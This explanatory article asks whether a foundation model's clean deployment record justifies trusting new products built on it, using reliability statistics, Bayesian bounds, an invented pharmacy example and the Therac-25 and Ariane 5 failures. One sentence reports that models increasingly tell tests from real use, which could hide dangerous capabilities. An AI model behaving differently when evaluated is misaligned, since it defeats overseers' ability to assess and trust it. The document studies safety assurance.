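# Does past deployment evidence carry over to new products built on the same pretrained model?

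## What is the evidence, and why is a pretrained model a hard case?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on a broad range of text, images or other data, and that many companies then adapt for their own products. The same model may power a shopping assistant, a tutoring app and a tool for summarising contracts. By the time a company plans a new product, people may have used the model for months and seen it behave well. If that history is a reason to trust the new product, the company can test less and launch sooner; otherwise, it has to start testing almost from scratch.

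Engineers have faced the same question about valves, relays and control software for decades. Their answers don't apply well to foundation models, partly because of how developers make these models.

### From model to product

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes development as a series of stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights (the numerical strengths of the connections between its units) to reduce its mistakes. The training task can be as simple as guessing a missing word in a sentence. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad information but is not specialised for any particular task.

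Fine-tuning is further training that changes the pretrained model's weights for a particular task or style. For example, a developer might continue training the model on a large collection of radiological images. A company can also adapt the model without changing its weights, by using a prompt that describes the task in ordinary language.

Neither step produces something the public can use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Here, "product" means the model together with its instructions, tools, filters, hosting and users. The distinction matters for evidence because people only use products, so a history of good behaviour is a history of how a model behaved with particular filters, instructions and users.

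Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) proposed the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey by more than 100 people in a community based at Stanford University. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it failed to convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting. They also warned that, because almost all the leading language systems of the day were adapted from a handful of models, an improvement or a defect in one of those models would spread to everything built on it. Researchers have since tried to measure how often products built on the same model fail together.

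Inheritance is also the best reason to think that old evidence carries over. If a model's flaws pass into its products, its strengths presumably do too. A defect in one product is a good reason to check for it in the next. Finding no defect is weaker evidence, because something other than the model may have kept it hidden. Bommasani and colleagues remark that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if the company adapting it takes precautions, in which case the product's clean history would be partly due to those precautions.

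### What the record consists of

Deployment evidence is what is known from real use of an earlier product, such as how much people used it, what failures were recorded, what users complained about and what monitoring found. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this information into three kinds. Integration and model-usage information covers which products run on a model and how heavily they use it. The model's host, the company that runs it on its servers, usually has this information. Application-usage information covers what people do with a product, and the product's developer usually has it. Information on incidents and impacts covers harms, near-misses and wider social effects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same three kinds for the most capable models, and gives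 activity logs, user feedback and coordinated reports of flaws as examples of application-usage data.

One firm may hold nearly all of this evidence. OpenAI, for example, develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the product. In other cases, the evidence is split between firms. Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. Stein and colleagues explain that the developer of such an application receives its users' data, while the host also processes the data but under an expectation of privacy. A newcomer who builds on the same model has neither firm's logs unless somebody shares them. If the model's developer has published the weights, there may be many small hosts and no central record.

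In *Quantifying Software Validation*, an article on when to stop testing ordinary software, Musa and Ackerman (1989) wanted two kinds of data before anyone computed reliability from use in the field. The first was a measure of how much the software had run, since a program that nobody runs never fails. They suggested building usage meters into the product. The second was a report of every failure, minor as well as major. A company with chat logs can easily count conversations, but complete failure reports are much harder to get, because a fluent wrong answer does not crash anything and the user may never learn that it was wrong.

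Public sources do not fill the gap. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three quantities: how readily people notice and report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. They also warn against treating missing data as an absence of harm. Their own case study shows how unstable such counts are. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two matching entries, each about one person's death. For 2025 they found twelve, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, so nearly all of that total must have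 come from the other six, which were reports of safety tests and composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The difference between the two years is therefore not evidence that harm rose several thousandfold.

A clean record, meaning a period of real use with no recorded failure of the kind in question, deserves the same suspicion, because the product may have failed when nobody was in a position to notice.

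### One model, two patterns of use

In an invented example, a retailer's shopping assistant has had 1,000,000 conversations with no recorded harmful answer. Customers asked about medicine doses in 100 of them. A company now plans to use the same model for a pharmacy assistant that will discuss doses in 20% of its conversations.

The two products differ in what Musa and Ackerman call the operational profile: the kinds of input a program receives and how often each occurs. The profile enters directly into the definition of failure probability, the chance that a product fails on one randomly drawn use. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a sum over all possible inputs:

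failure probability = Σ (chance that input x occurs) × (1 if the product fails on x, 0 if it does not)

They had image classifiers in mind, where each picture has a right label and the network either predicts it or doesn't. Bengio and colleagues note that current systems can give inconsistent outputs even to identical inputs, so for a chatbot the 1 or 0 becomes a probability between 0 and 1, but the structure of the sum stays the same.

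Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a harmful answer to one dose question in 200, in either product, and never gives one on any other subject. Dose questions make up 0.01% of the retailer's conversations, so the retailer's failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.005, or one conversation in two million, and it would be unsurprising to see no failures in the first million. Dose questions make up 20% of the pharmacy's conversations, so its failure probability is 0.2 × 0.005, or one conversation in a thousand. This is 2,000 times higher with the same model, because the pharmacy's users ask about doses more often.

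A model's failure rate is not well defined unless we specify who is using the model and what they are asking it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats reliability as user-centred and requires assessors to model the operational profile explicitly.

Counting only the 100 conversations about doses, and not the other 999,900, would be more honest, but "dose question" is still a loose category. A shopper may ask how many tablets of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day, while someone using a pharmacy assistant may ask about a small child or about two prescriptions that interact. All 100 conversations could be of the easy kind, and we could not tell from the total alone.

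### Failures that nobody can list

An engineer who moves a valve from one plant to another also faces a changed operational profile, with a different pressure, perhaps a different fluid, and more frequent opening and closing. The job is manageable because she can list the valve's failure modes, the distinct ways it can go wrong. It can stick open, stick shut, leak or respond too slowly. For each failure mode, she can ask whether the new conditions make it more likely and then run a test. A reviewer can do something similar with a short control program by reading every line and tracing it back to a requirement.

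Musa and Ackerman observe that all but the most trivial programs have orders of magnitude more distinct input combinations than anyone could test, and that a single bit among thousands may separate a run that succeeds from one that fails. They therefore used statistics instead of checking every case. They could still assume, though, that each failure came from a fault, a set of incorrectly written instructions, and that a programmer could prevent the failure by changing those instructions.

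Even that assumption fails for a pretrained model. Its behaviour comes from weights (175 billion of them in OpenAI's GPT-3) that are learned in training rather than written by a programmer, so there is no section on medicine doses for a reviewer to read or a programmer to fix. Zhao and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of requirements that can be traced to the implementation, with training data standing in for a specification and describing the task incompletely at best. Bommasani and colleagues use the word "emergence" for behaviour that is induced by training rather than explicitly constructed. Their leading example is GPT-3's ability to take up a new task from a prompt, which its developers had neither specifically trained it to do nor anticipated. Developers who did not foresee an ability could hardly have listed the ways it might go wrong.

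Success on one input is also a poor guide to success on similar inputs. Dong and colleagues, who work on classifiers, build their method around adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from one the network handles correctly but get a different answer. They find a reliability assessment of a learned component unconvincing if it leaves out robustness to such small changes. For the pharmacy, this means that a correct answer to one wording of a question does not show that the model will answer another wording correctly.

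People do know some of the ways these models fail. Bengio and colleagues name fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice, and any competent team would test a pharmacy assistant for the first and the last. But these categories are broad, and nobody can show that the list is complete or say which particular questions will cause a failure. Developers add to the list largely by watching the models in use. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes one tool for this, Clio, which Anthropic built for its model Claude. Clio groups a batch of conversations by similarity and then uses Claude to label the groups, in order to find "unknown unknowns" in how people use the model. Unlike a valve manufacturer, who knows what the valve is for, the developer of a general-purpose model has to learn from the logs what its customers are doing before it can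 ask how the model fails at it.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which results from pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how a system performs in real settings. They add that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

Deployment evidence is more useful for a pretrained model than for a valve, because real use exposes failures that nobody thought to test for. For the same reason, the evidence is harder to apply to a new product. The new use can expose failures that the old one never triggered, and there is no list of possible failures to check the old use against.

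### Four kinds of change

The usual statistical argument from past deployment assumes that the probability of failure is constant. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that neither the system nor its environment changes. A new product breaks that assumption in at least one of four ways.

A new product may differ only in its users or their tasks. The pharmacy example is such a case if dose questions rise from 0.01% of conversations to 20% and nothing else changes. This is the simplest change to describe because only the operational profile differs, but Zhao and colleagues still count profile changes as a major challenge for every argument from past use.

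The software around the model may be new. The pharmacy company might connect the model to a drug database, write longer instructions or choose different filters. These changes could make the product safer than the retailer's, or they could remove whatever had kept the retailer's record clean. If the retailer's assistant answered most medical questions with advice to see a pharmacist, its 100 dose conversations are evidence about that refusal and provide little evidence about whether the model gets doses right. Added tools can also expand a system's abilities in unpredictable ways, as Stein and colleagues note.

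Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The company might train the model further on answers written by pharmacists, to improve its answers about doses. With ordinary software, a reviewer could compare the old code with the new and see what had changed. Comparing two sets of weights gives a very long list of slightly different numbers, and the reviewer cannot tell directly from that list which behaviours have changed. The weights can also change after release while the product keeps the same name, since developers often update released systems by continual fine-tuning, according to Bengio and colleagues.

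The largest step is to a successor model, a newer model that replaces an older one in the same product or product line. It may share a maker and a brand with its predecessor but come from a new round of pretraining, on different data and at a different scale. GPT-3, for example, had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. A newly pretrained model is not the same component as its predecessor, so evidence about the predecessor carries over only if there is some regularity in how the developer's models turn out.

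A real project would probably combine these changes. The pharmacy company would have new users from the first day, would very likely add a drug database and some fine-tuning, and might learn before launch that its supplier was moving customers to a newer model. If the assistant gave a customer a wrong dose, the retailer's million conversations would not help identify which change was responsible.

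## How much does a clean record prove if nothing changes?

Past evidence is easiest to apply when the product doesn't change. Suppose the retailer in the invented example keeps the same model, instructions, hosting and mix of customers after its 1,000,000 conversations with no recorded harmful answer. The retailer can then use statistics to set fairly precise limits on what it can claim, if several conditions hold. Language model products rarely meet all of these conditions, even when nobody has deliberately changed anything important.

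### An upper bound on the failure probability

Call the failure probability p, and suppose that conversations are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a long clean record very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

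p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. For the retailer, the 95% upper bound is 3 failures per million conversations.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be well below it. In the invented example, the assistant gave a harmful answer in one conversation in two million, a sixth of the limit. An assistant with that rate would have about a 61% chance of completing a million conversations without a failure. One with four times that rate would still have about a 14% chance, so the retailer cannot confidently tell the two apart from a clean record.

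The bound also depends on which conversations we count. The retailer can claim that fewer than 3 in a million of all conversations go wrong. But only 100 of the conversations were about medicine doses, so even though all 100 were clean, it can claim only that fewer than about 3 in 100 dose conversations go wrong.

### An even chance of the same again

A company may be more interested in whether the next stretch of use will be clean too. To answer that, we need a starting belief about p, which we then update with the record by Bayes' theorem. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean uses, the updated belief has density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging the chance of m more clean uses, (1 − p)^m, over that belief gives

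chance of m more clean uses = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If m equals n, the result is barely above one half, so after a million clean conversations the retailer has only about an even chance of another clean million. Its chance is 99% for the next 10,000 conversations and 9% for the next ten million. A clean record is therefore good evidence only for a period much shorter than the record itself.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for hours of operation, starting from a flat prior on the failure rate. They used it to argue that nobody can demonstrate very high reliability by watching a system work. Civil aircraft, for example, must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10^9 hours. An observer with no other evidence would have to watch for 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure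 to get an even chance of 10^9 more. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, and they accept that some products, such as American telephone switches, have shown very high reliability this way, but that evidence arrives only after the product is in mass use.

One objection to the flat prior is that engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini concede this and ask how much an assessor would need to know beforehand. In their example, software has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the software already had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test. The test raised the figure by only four percentage points, so almost all of the confidence came from the prior.

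That starting confidence also needs a justification, which a developer's track record could provide. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n of a developer's earlier products met the target, an assessor who began with no opinion should expect the next one to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, there is still a one-in-seven chance that the next product will miss the target. They think this estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

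The uniform prior isn't especially cautious either. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an example in which 4,602 clean uses under that prior support a 90% chance that the next 500 will also be clean. They then apply conservative Bayesian inference, a method that takes the few prior beliefs an assessor can defend and finds the worst conclusion compatible with them. When they keep only the amount of belief the uniform prior places in each of three ranges of p, the same claim requires between 41,000 and 49,000 clean uses.

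A shopping assistant does not need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and a popular chatbot gets far more use than most safety equipment ever will. For modest claims, a million conversations would be enough if the retailer could be sure they were free of failures.

### Failures that nobody records

Both calculations treat "no recorded failure" as "no failure". Suppose the retailer records only a fraction d of its failures. Each conversation then adds a failure to the record with probability d × p, and this is the quantity that the clean record limits:

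d × p ≤ 3/n, so p ≤ 3/(dn)

If only one failure in ten is recorded, the retailer's upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 100,000. That is the same bound it would get from 100,000 fully checked conversations with no failures found.

One in ten may be too high. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) cites a study of medical device problems by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The study found that the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. With d at 1%, the retailer's bound would be 3 in 10,000. Hospitals also have staff trained to notice harm, which a shopper at home lacks.

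The retailer can't work out d from the clean record, because zero recorded failures is consistent with any value of d. It would have to estimate d separately, perhaps by asking pharmacists to reread a random sample of conversations, or by planting known bad answers in the logs to see how many its monitoring catches. Even then, d is an average over different kinds of failure. Monitoring may catch almost every insult but miss almost every plausible but wrong dose. The average would then make the clean record look like much stronger evidence about doses than it is.

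### When the arithmetic applies

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets out the conditions under which engineers may use this kind of arithmetic. A proven-in-use argument uses a component's past service record in place of some other evidence of its safety.

Schäbe and Braband model software as deterministic, meaning that the same sequence of inputs always produces the same output. Failures look random because inputs arrive unpredictably and occasionally form a sequence that the software handles wrongly. A theorem by Grigelionis shows that the failures together approximate a Poisson process if there are many faults, each rarely triggered and independent of the others, and conditions do not drift. In a Poisson process, failures arrive at a constant average rate, and the number in one period is independent of the number in the next. A chatbot that chooses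 its words partly at random can still fit Schäbe and Braband's model, because they treat random choices inside the software like random influences from outside.

The environment must be typical of the component's use and must stay similar over time. But the retailer's customers ask more about medicines in the flu season, and regular users learn which requests work and start trying harder ones. The company can watch for these changes because its logs contain every question. It will notice if the share of dose questions triples, but it is less likely to notice a shift from easy dose questions to hard ones.

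The component must also stay the same, and Schäbe and Braband say that a component with a bug fix usually counts as a different one. If the retailer has 20,000 conversations a week and edits the assistant's instructions every Monday, a strict reading splits its million conversations into fifty separate records of 20,000 each. The bound for the current version is then 15 in 100,000, fifty times weaker than the bound from all million conversations. The model's host might also change the product without the retailer knowing, by updating the weights or switching to a compressed copy that is cheaper to run.

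The strict reading is less excessive than it sounds, because nobody can trace which of a language model's answers a new sentence in its instructions will affect. A new greeting probably has no effect on answers about painkillers, but tracing can't confirm that. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about ordinary software. They say that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that the only way they see to become confident in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

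Restarting the count after a repair can be less cautious than keeping the earlier failure in it. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Littlewood and Wright on what to do when software fails during a test and a programmer repairs it. Suppose an assessor needs 4,602 clean uses and the software fails on the hundredth. If she discards the record and starts again, she can stop at use 4,702. If she keeps the failure in the count and assumes that the repair achieved nothing, she needs 9,229 uses in total. A company that patches every reported harm and then advertises its clean record since the last patch is using the first method, which makes its record look better.

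Failures must be rare and independent. Within a conversation they are not independent, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input and it may repeat a mistake. This is a reason to count conversations rather than single messages. Separate conversations can also fail together, for instance when thousands of customers ask the assistant the same question after a product recall.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens when an assessor isn't sure that a program's uses succeed or fail independently of each other. In one example, she starts 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to become confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. If she assumes independence, every clean use makes her more confident. If she allows for some chance that failures cluster, and takes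 the worst case compatible with her beliefs, her confidence rises for a while and then falls as the clean record gets longer.

This happens because a very long run of successes starts to need an explanation other than reliability. Software with even a small independent chance of failure should have failed by then, but a run can continue indefinitely if its outcomes all tend to go the same way, perhaps because the test cases were easy or the checker was missing failures. Salako and Zhao find that confidence doesn't fall in this way if the software might be entirely free of faults, but nobody could seriously claim that a language model might be. Theirs is a worst-case result, so the retailer need not treat each clean week as bad news, but it should question whether its monitoring works if a million conversations have produced no recorded harm.

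Finally, Schäbe and Braband require a complete record of both use and failures, as Musa and Ackerman did. Recording every failure is probably the condition that language model products are furthest from meeting.

### Therac-25: a clean record that was too short and probably misleading

Schäbe and Braband apply their requirements to two well-known cases. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

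Schäbe and Braband imagine somebody making a proven-in-use argument on the day before the first accident. They assume about 20 machine-years of use, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day, which makes 100,000 treatments, half of them before June 1985. They call that half "50,000 flawless operating hours" and compare it with the 300,000 hours that an international safety standard demands for its lowest level. These are treatments rather than hours, and a machine that treats 20 patients in a working day spends much less than an hour on each. The real number of hours must have been lower, so their conclusion that the record was far too short still holds.

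If n counts treatments, the 3/n bound for 50,000 clean treatments is 6 overdoses per 100,000. On the same estimates, the next 50,000 treatments included six overdoses, which is twice that rate. If the risk per treatment had been constant, the chance of all six falling in the second half would have been one in 64. The usage figures are too rough for this calculation to be conclusive, but Leveson and Turner give good reasons to think the early record was misleading.

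A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine over two years before its first serious accident there. In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected the letter. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and a quick enough correction during that time led to an overdose. AECL, the manufacturer, could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist explained that the typing had to be fast. Months of use by slower typists had done little to reveal it. The operators had become faster with practice, so the risk could have gone up even with no change to the machine or its software. The same could happen with a chatbot as its users gain experience.

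AECL also failed to recognise accidents when it heard about them, and it used a supposedly clean record to dismiss a report that should have counted against that record. After a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening of the skin, the company wrote to the hospital in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Patients in Georgia and Ontario had already received overdoses.

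An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault but injured nobody, because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the fault blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using the machine. The Therac-20's record of no injuries therefore reflected the software and the circuits together. AECL reused some of that software in the Therac-25 but did not copy all of the hardware protection.

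### Ariane 5: a record that did not cover the new flight path

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

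One routine in that software aligned the unit before launch. On earlier rockets, engineers had let it keep running after lift-off so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but they kept it. The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The back-up unit, which ran identical software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

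Schäbe and Braband count 116 error-free missions for the software on Ariane 4. Some of those flights took place after 1996, so the engineers had a shorter record at the time. Even 116 clean flights would only bound the probability of failure at about 2.6% per flight, but a longer record would not have helped. The software could have flown a million missions on Ariane 4's flight path without this failure, because the number stayed within its range there, but on Ariane 5's path the failure was practically certain.

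The old record also influenced testing. The engineers used software substitutes for the real units in the full flight simulations. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. It found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

The engineers could also have caught the problem on paper. They had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the one that overflowed unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked the margin against the new flight path. A company that moves a language model from shopping to pharmacy can't do a similar check, because the model has no such margin.

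## How can an old record be counted towards a changed product?

The Ariane engineers treated an old record as if it applied in full. The pharmacy company would also be wrong to ignore the old record, because a million conversations with the same model are some evidence about its product. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the company can recalculate the record for the new mix. If the model has changed, the company needs a reason to believe that the new product is no worse than the old one, and a way to work out how much weight to give that belief.

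### Recalculating the record for a new mix of inputs

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, group the inputs into types, which turns the sum for the failure probability into:

failure probability = Σ (share of inputs that are of type i) × (failure rate on type i)

If the product stays the same, a company can take the failure rates from the old record and the shares from the new use, because the failure rates depend on the product and the shares depend on the users.

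The retailer's 100 clean conversations about doses put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for dose questions. Dose questions make up 20% of the pharmacy's conversations, so they could contribute up to 0.2 × 3%, or 0.6%, to its failure probability. The other 80% could contribute only about 2 in a million, because the retailer has so much evidence about them. The pharmacy's bound is therefore about 0.6%, which is about 2,000 times the retailer's bound of 3 in a million. To match the retailer's bound, the pharmacy would need 200,000 clean conversations about doses, which is as many as it would collect in its first million conversations.

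This calculation assumes that dose questions are equally hard in both products. Salako and colleagues make the same assumption explicit: within each type, the inputs must be distributed in the same way in both settings. That is doubtful here, since shoppers may ask mostly easy questions. The company could sort the conversations more finely, but then it has less evidence about each type. Suppose that the retailer's 100 dose conversations break down as follows:

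| Type of conversation | Clean conversations at the retailer | 95% bound on failure rate | Share at the pharmacy | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult dose of a common painkiller | 95 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Dose for a small child | 5 | 45% | 8% | 3.6% |
| Two medicines that may interact | 0 | 100% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Everything else | 999,900 | 0.0003% | 80% | 0.0002% |

The bound is now about 6%, ten times the earlier 0.6%, although the record and the pharmacy's customers are the same. A strict calculation would give a slightly higher figure, because we can be less than 95% confident that several 95% bounds all hold at once. The earlier bound was lower only because it treated 95 easy conversations as evidence about the hard ones.

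Moving from a harder use to an easier one is much simpler. Salako and colleagues describe engineers who test a system under more stressful conditions than it will meet in service. If the types of input with higher failure rates were more common in the old setting, the failure probability in the new setting can't be higher, even if the engineers don't know any of the individual rates. A company could use this argument to move a pharmacy assistant with a long clean record to a shop, but it would still have to be right about which questions are hard. For software faults, Salako and colleagues rely on experience of which types of input tend to cause failures, and this supports a claim only about what to expect on average.

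### Inputs that the old product never received

The retailer had no conversations about medicines that interact, so the table gives that type a bound of 100%. This follows from the formula for a clean record, because the chance of no failures in zero conversations is 1 whatever the failure rate. The record therefore can't rule out a model that gets every such question wrong. Reweighting can't help when there are no conversations of that type to reweight, so the company must either test the model on those questions or assume it gets them all wrong.

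Statisticians can estimate how often future inputs will be of a type not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose the retailer sorts its million conversations into narrow types and finds 2,000 types that occurred only once. It can then expect about 0.2% of its next conversations to be of a type it has never seen. Even if the assistant failed in all of those conversations, this would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the retailer's failure probability.

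The pharmacy can't use that figure, because the estimate assumes the next conversation comes from the same stream as the earlier ones. Questions about interacting medicines might make up one in a million of the retailer's conversations and one in 50 of the pharmacy's. The retailer's logs can be used to estimate how common the unseen types are in total among shoppers, but not among people collecting prescriptions.

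The estimate also depends on how finely the retailer sorts its conversations. If two conversations count as the same type only when their wording is identical, nearly every conversation is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If all questions about medicines count as one type, the estimate may be close to zero. To be really useful, the sorting would have to group questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for a language model.

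### What it is worth to believe that the new product is no worse

Reweighting also fails when the company changes the model's weights, because the old failure rates may no longer hold for any type of input. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study this kind of case in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, using the example of a nuclear plant that replaces its protection system with one that everybody expects to be better. The new system does the same job in the same surroundings.

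They extend conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Salako and Muhammad applied to a single product, to a pair of products. The old product has failure probability pA and the new one has pB. For a full Bayesian analysis, the assessor would have to say how likely she thinks every possible pair of values is. Hardly anyone could do that honestly, so she states only a few beliefs about pA and pB.

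The central belief is the no-worse-than claim, which the assessor holds with confidence c:

P(pB ≤ pA) = c

In the simplest case she knows pA exactly. The expected value of pB is then an average over two possibilities:

E[pB] = c × (expected pB if the new product is no worse) + (1 − c) × (expected pB if it is worse)

If the new product is no worse, the highest value pB can take is pA. If it is worse, she has said nothing about how much worse, so the highest value is 1, meaning that it fails every time. Putting in these two values gives the bound:

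E[pB] ≤ c × pA + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − pA)c

Suppose the old product fails once in 10,000 uses (pA = 0.0001) and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse (c = 0.9). The bound is then about 0.10, a thousand times the old failure probability. Almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt, so it would still be 0.10 even if the old product could never fail. The assessor would need to be about 99.99% confident to bring the bound down to 0.0002, twice the old rate.

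In practice she wouldn't know pA exactly either. If the retailer takes its statistical bound to mean it can be 95% sure that pA is at most 3 in a million, then in the worst case the remaining 5% doubt adds to the 10% doubt about the new product, and its bound rises to about 0.15.

Nobody thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot will give a harmful answer in every conversation, but the method uses only the beliefs the assessor has stated, and she hasn't stated that one. She could add a belief about how bad the new product might be if it is worse, but she would have to defend it, and trying the new product a few times is easier.

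### How a few new tests change the result

Littlewood and colleagues calculate how much it helps if the new system also passes some tests. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Without tests, the new system's worst-case expected failure probability is 0.11. It falls to 0.005 after ten tests without a failure, and to 0.00104 after 1,000. If the assessor had no tests but were certain that the new system was no worse, the figure would be 0.011, so in this example ten tests without a failure lower it more than that certainty would.

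The tests help so much because they rule out the worst possibilities. A product that always fails can't pass one test, and a product that fails half the time has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten. In the earlier example, with pA = 0.0001 and c = 0.9, the same method gives about 0.0005 after 100 clean tests and 0.00014 after 1,000. The tests must be a random sample of the cases the new product will handle in use, so a thousand questions about ordinary painkillers would not be a suitable sample for the pharmacy.

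In these examples, the bound never falls below the value the assessor claimed for the old product, however many tests the new one passes. This is because she has said that the new product is probably no worse, and in the worst case consistent with that, it is exactly as bad. Littlewood and colleagues show that this limit disappears if she has some confidence that both systems are free of faults, but the developer of a language model can't have that confidence. She can also lower the limit by describing her beliefs about the old product in more detail, including the chance that it is much better than she can prove. Her doubt about the improvement then determines how far the bound can fall.

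A weak no-worse-than claim may not save any testing. Littlewood and colleagues compare their method with a standard calculation that ignores the old system and requires 99% confidence. The comparison is rough, because their method limits an expected value and the standard one gives a confidence level. In one example, an assessor who is 90% confident in the improvement needs 100,000 failure-free tests to support a claim that needs about 40,000 under the standard calculation. An assessor who is certain of the improvement can use 100,000 tests to support a stronger claim that would otherwise need 175,000.

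### Why the old product's reliability is an optimistic starting point

Littlewood and colleagues show that a company would be optimistic, not cautious, if it tried to avoid these complications by starting with the same beliefs about the new product's reliability as it holds about the old one's, and then updating them with the new product's test results. This is true even if the new product is certain to be at least as reliable as the old one.

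In one example, the assessor's beliefs about the old system give it an average failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. Before any tests, the simple argument and the worst-case method both give the new system the same figure. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the simple argument gives about 9 in a million, while the worst case compatible with her beliefs is about 26 in a million, nearly three times as high.

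The difference arises because the tests detect a bad system more easily than a mediocre one. The assessor thinks there is some chance that the old system was quite bad, say one failure in 200 uses. If she gives the new system the same chance of being that bad, a long run of clean tests practically rules that out, and her estimate of its reliability rises quickly. But the new system may have improved on a bad predecessor only enough to be mediocre, and clean tests do less to rule that out because a mediocre system is much more likely than a bad one to pass them.

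Littlewood and colleagues think that their results apply equally to one system in two environments, where the corresponding claim is that the new environment is no more demanding than the old. They cite Ariane 5 as a case where people believed this and were wrong. The simple argument would fail for the pharmacy because the pharmacy's questions are harder than the retailer's, and it would be optimistic even if they were no harder.

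### How many old uses replace one new use?

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example of this trade. An autonomous vehicle has driven in a city during autumn and winter without a failure, and its developer wants to make a claim about spring and summer. The unit of evidence is a scenario, a short sequence of events on the road. Difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor light, make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer.

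The assessor starts out 80% confident that the vehicle fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios, and equally confident of the same limit for summer. She is also 90% confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. She wants to know how confident she can be that its failure probability in summer is at most one in 1,000. Given these beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 such summer scenarios, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one.

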